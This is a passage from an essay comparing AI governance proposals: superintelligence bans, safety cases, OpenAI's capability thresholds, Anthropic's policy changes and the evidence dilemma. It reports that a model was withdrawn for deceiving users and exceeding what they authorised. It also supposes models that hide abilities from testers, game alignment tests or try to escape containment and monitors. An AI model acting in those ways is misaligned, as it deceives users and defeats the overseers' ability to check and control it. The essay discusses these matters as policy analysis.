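| OpenAI's industry proposal | Any leading developer | That its safeguards are sufficient, starting with monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | The developer stays below the threshold |
| Amodei's outline | Developers at capability thresholds, regulators otherwise | Developers: adequate safeguards. Regulators: unacceptable risk | Not specified | Government agencies, helped by licensed testers | Developers: the agency may block the model. Regulators: it goes ahead |
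| *AI as Normal Technology* | Anyone who wants to restrict AI | That the restriction is justified | Reasons that people who doubt the risk could accept | Democratic governments | Development continues while society prepares for harm |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | That they have internal controls | Whatever they promised | Outside auditors and company boards | No legal penalty |

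### Bans with and without a way out

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories disagree about most other things. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti lists among them Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

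Consensus is hard to reach because a determined minority can withhold it. If scientists are as difficult to persuade as the two groups in the 2023 collaboration, developers could know how to build superintelligence safely for years before enough people agreed that they did.

Even good evidence of safety might not win public support. People could believe that superintelligence would obey its owners and still oppose it because they distrust those owners or want to keep their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs reasons that everyone could accept before it restricts AI. Under the statement, developers would have to meet a similar standard before building superintelligence.

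The UK bill has no such conditions. ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti runs, drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The definition depends on what a system could do, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by arguing that its system is well behaved. The developer could still argue that the system isn't powerful enough to meet the definition, but nobody can test that before the system exists.

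For this reason the bill also covers "precursors", the resources that could contribute to superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, a draft written before the bill reached Parliament, would have the government monitor and restrict precursors, and prohibit them where appropriate. Officials would have to decide how much a chip or a model must contribute to count as a precursor, a question biologists also argue about with mirror ribosomes.

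More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill to ban superintelligence, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

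U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until the country has comprehensive federal rules. The ban would stay in force whatever the evidence showed, unless Congress repealed it. The pause would end once the rules existed, even if no one had shown that AI was safe.

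Miotti's case for a ban clearly relies on default-failure reasoning. He argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because no human could control superintelligence whenever it arrived. On that view, nobody needs to identify the step at which things would go wrong to justify a ban. A skeptic who thinks disaster requires many separate failures would want to know which of them the ban prevents, and whether a less drastic measure could prevent one of the others.

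### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that companies in safety-critical industries have long had to write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI and argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to release. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

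Developers have less to prove when they only have to show that a system is safe for a stated use. A company training an AI agent might claim only that the agent can't do serious harm outside the computers it is training on, without having to show that it would be harmless in every setting. The company could support this claim by arguing that the agent is unlikely to try, that the computers would contain it, and that monitors would catch it. It would also need evidence that these protections wouldn't all fail together.

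On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI behaves in new and complicated ways at each level of capability.

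Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the process set out in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case, and someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent. The first team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alarm within a set time.

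Requiring a dissent is close to Ord and colleagues' recommendation that a separate team try to prove a physics experiment dangerous. The vetoes also put the burden on the people who want to continue, since they must persuade every reviewer. But all the reviewers work for a company that loses money when a run stops. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that when AI companies report on the safety of their own models, "we can't trust them completely." He added that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

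The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee these decisions, so the people judging safety are a little further from those training the model, but still inside the organisation.

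OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold back a model. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and exceeded what they had authorised. In that case, however, the tests had produced evidence of a problem. A harder test of the new rule would be a model with no visible problem but a weak safety case.

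### Thresholds and the position of rivals

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, would apply a similar rule to every leading developer. Developers could pass each of a series of capability thresholds only by "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can reliably monitor what the model is doing. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

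OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal doesn't name a judge or a penalty.

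OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, so proof that a system had the right goals would not be enough. This is stricter than many safety proposals, but OpenAI leaves society to decide where the limit should be.

The company says it needs common standards because it paused training in September without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. Anthropic had already changed its own rules over the same problem. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would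 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Before the change, whether Anthropic had to pause depended on whether it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Afterwards it also depended on how close its rivals were. Suppose two companies following the new rule are level, and both find that their safeguards are inadequate. Neither has to stop, because neither has a significant lead. There is a real argument for the change, since a pause might achieve little if a less careful company took the lead, but it allows a company to carry on after failing to meet its burden of proof.

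Amodei's outline would use the law to solve this problem, with two different burdens of proof. For models in general, government agencies or licensed testers would look for danger, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. At certain capability thresholds, a developer would have to show matching improvements in safety before the government allowed training or release. A test that finds no danger would let a model through under the first rule, but may leave the developer without the evidence it needs under the second.

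Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would expire unless the regulator extended it. Researchers would get time to look for problems, and the company would not have to prove that there were none. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told a reporter that the waiting periods were too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

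In the essay described in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited and the whole wait counted as lost time, one wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. He therefore also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic has begun with a smaller step, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It says no particular incident prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence than OpenAI's cancelled release that a company will sometimes slow down before it finds a specific problem.

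Some people doubt that Anthropic wants such laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, another nonprofit, notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Like Thierer's requirement that harm be immediate, this standard could prevent action against a danger still years away.

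### Leaving the burden on those who want restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction. They want society to get better at limiting the damage from AI, whoever causes it, for example by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in software. They worry that governments that rely on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands will be unprepared when somebody gets it anyway. They also support several duties for companies, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protections.

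Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to learn because they think AI will take decades to spread through the economy. Much of their disagreement with supporters of a ban is therefore about pace, which also divided the two groups in 2023. If AI could go from useful to uncontrollable in a year, society might have no smaller disasters to learn from.

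The US administration also leaves the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, but for a different reason. President Trump argues that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He hasn't said what evidence of danger would change his position. The administration does have some concern about superintelligence, and Vice President JD Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

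On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The companies have promised to show that they are careful, but the government can't punish a company that fails to do so. Amodei welcomed the accord and warned that even one company could endanger the public by abandoning its promises.

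The British government has taken a middle position. In December 2025 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute's role was to build up evidence about the risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A guest commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank, objects that the institute relies on companies to volunteer their models for testing and couldn't protect Britain from a system built elsewhere. Ministers made a similar argument when they rejected emergency powers to shut AI down, saying that blocking a system in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it abroad.

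### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts with the backing of 30 countries, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI can improve quickly and unexpectedly. Measures taken early, on little evidence, may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late to protect people.

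How long to wait depends on whether a warning will come in time. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a precaution that is certain to prevent it. A government can take the precaution now, or wait and take it at the same price if it gets a clear warning. If p is the chance that the danger is real and w is the chance that a real danger gives a usable warning, acting now is cheaper on average when

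p > 1/(w + 1,000(1 − w))

| Chance of a usable warning | Act now if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |

If there were no chance of a warning, both groups' final medians in the 2023 collaboration would justify acting now. If there were a 50% chance of a usable warning, the skeptics would wait. The concerned group, whose median was 20%, would wait only if they were about 99.6% sure of one. This is one reason James's comparison of society to an immune system matters. People who expect small accidents to reveal dangerous AI can reasonably ask for proof of danger first.

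A warning is useful only if the government can act on it before the disaster. Anthropic used to support mainly transparency laws because it thought the risks were too unclear for precise rules. In June 2026, after its model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage AI could do in cybersecurity, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests and an agency that could block models, as regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the change. The evidence arrived before any catastrophe, as people who favor waiting for it would hope, but nearly six months later he was still asking Congress to pass such laws.

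The *International AI Safety Report* discusses two ways to ease the dilemma. A government can save time after a warning by deciding in advance which discoveries would trigger which precautions. It can also require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which is useful even if no warning comes, but only if developers can provide that evidence.

### Does a demand for proof amount to a ban?

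Nobody can test superintelligence before building it, and building it may be the dangerous part. A law that required proof of safety beforehand might therefore stop anyone from ever building it. Some politicians have asked for proof that nobody could give even for existing systems. In September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen said OpenAI should withdraw GPT-6 Astra if it could not "guarantee safety", as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports.

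One reply is that a regulator doesn't have to ask for a guarantee, because a safety case needs to show only that the risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Developers could also proceed in stages, as biologists did with recombinant DNA, and use the results from one model to argue for building a slightly stronger one. That works if each model's results are a good predictor of how the next will behave, but not if new abilities appear suddenly or a model hides them from its testers. OpenAI says safety cases are hard to write because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability.

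Developers might also need to establish only one strong point. Giddings and Mangano didn't have to know everything about black holes to argue that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. If engineers could show that an AI had no way to act outside a sealed computer, they wouldn't need to understand its goals. But such a system wouldn't be worth much to its owner, and every useful connection to the outside world would need its own safety argument.

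Supporters of a ban can also accept the objection. If nobody can show that superintelligence would be safe, they may say, then nobody should build it yet. The promised benefits of superintelligence are far larger than those of mirror bacteria, so banning it would mean giving up more if those promises are realistic. Miotti tries to limit this loss by leaving other AI alone, but his opponents may think the most valuable uses would need something close to superintelligence.

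The same objection applies to the opposite rule, because nobody can prove that an unbuilt system would be dangerous. A law that required such proof before any restriction would in effect permit every system. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They conclude that judging models one at a time is bound to fail, and that companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about whether anyone can estimate these risks, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion because they disagree with Westover and Sheffield about what should happen when nobody knows the risk.

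Even a clear numerical standard would be easier to meet before some judges than others. Suppose a developer has to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. A judge who starts with the skeptics' 0.12% would approve the system without any evidence. A judge who starts with the concerned group's 20% would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it isn't. Those forecasts covered all AI until 2100, so the chance for one system should be lower, but the judges would still differ. A law that doesn't say who judges therefore leaves much of the standard undefined. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks who would audit the companies' risk reports under Amodei's plan and decide whether they were good enough.

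### Evidence that nobody has produced yet

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues that much of this debate is about who should verify companies' safety claims, when the companies have not yet made claims precise enough to verify. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also says that no company has made public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI.

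If she is right, a regulator could adopt any of the proposals in the table and still be unable to apply it well. A company wouldn't know what to put in a safety case, and a government trying to prove danger would have the same trouble. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, and independent scientists could form their own views and check whether an evaluator had been too friendly to the company it was investigating.

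Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which includes an appendix on methods but leaves out the team's code and the instructions it gave to the AI tools that helped with the analysis. The omission matters because Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Companies also have secrets to protect. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, have so far given them less.

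Cotra's argument doesn't depend on trusting her, though she works for an evaluator and so has some interest in more evaluation. Anyone can read a company's published claims and ask what result would show them to be false. A fairer criticism is that better evidence may take too long. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so researchers may have less time to study each model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and that body may have to write rules before people agree on how to measure the risk.

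Cotra doesn't think companies should wait for a complete science of AI risk before being careful. She wants them to keep slowing down on their own when they need to, and expects lasting safety to require standards that apply to every company in every country. More evidence wouldn't make everyone agree, since resolving even the best cruxes in the 2023 collaboration would have left most of the disagreement.

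### Different forecasts, same rule

People can support publishing this evidence without agreeing about the risk. Suppose publishing it would cost one hundred-thousandth of what a catastrophe would, and would reduce the risk by 1%. By the rule for precautions that only partly work, it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The median skeptic, at 0.12%, would narrowly support it, as would the concerned group. Narayanan and Kapoor can support it without using a probability, because transparency would also help people deal with ordinary harms from AI.

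People with similar forecasts can support different rules. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Many supporters of a ban are about as worried, yet Anthropic's chief executive calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Suppose a ban would do a hundredth as much harm as a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should then support the ban only if it would remove more than 5% of that risk. They could share every fear in the Statement on Superintelligence and still refuse to sign it because they expect only careful developers to obey a ban.
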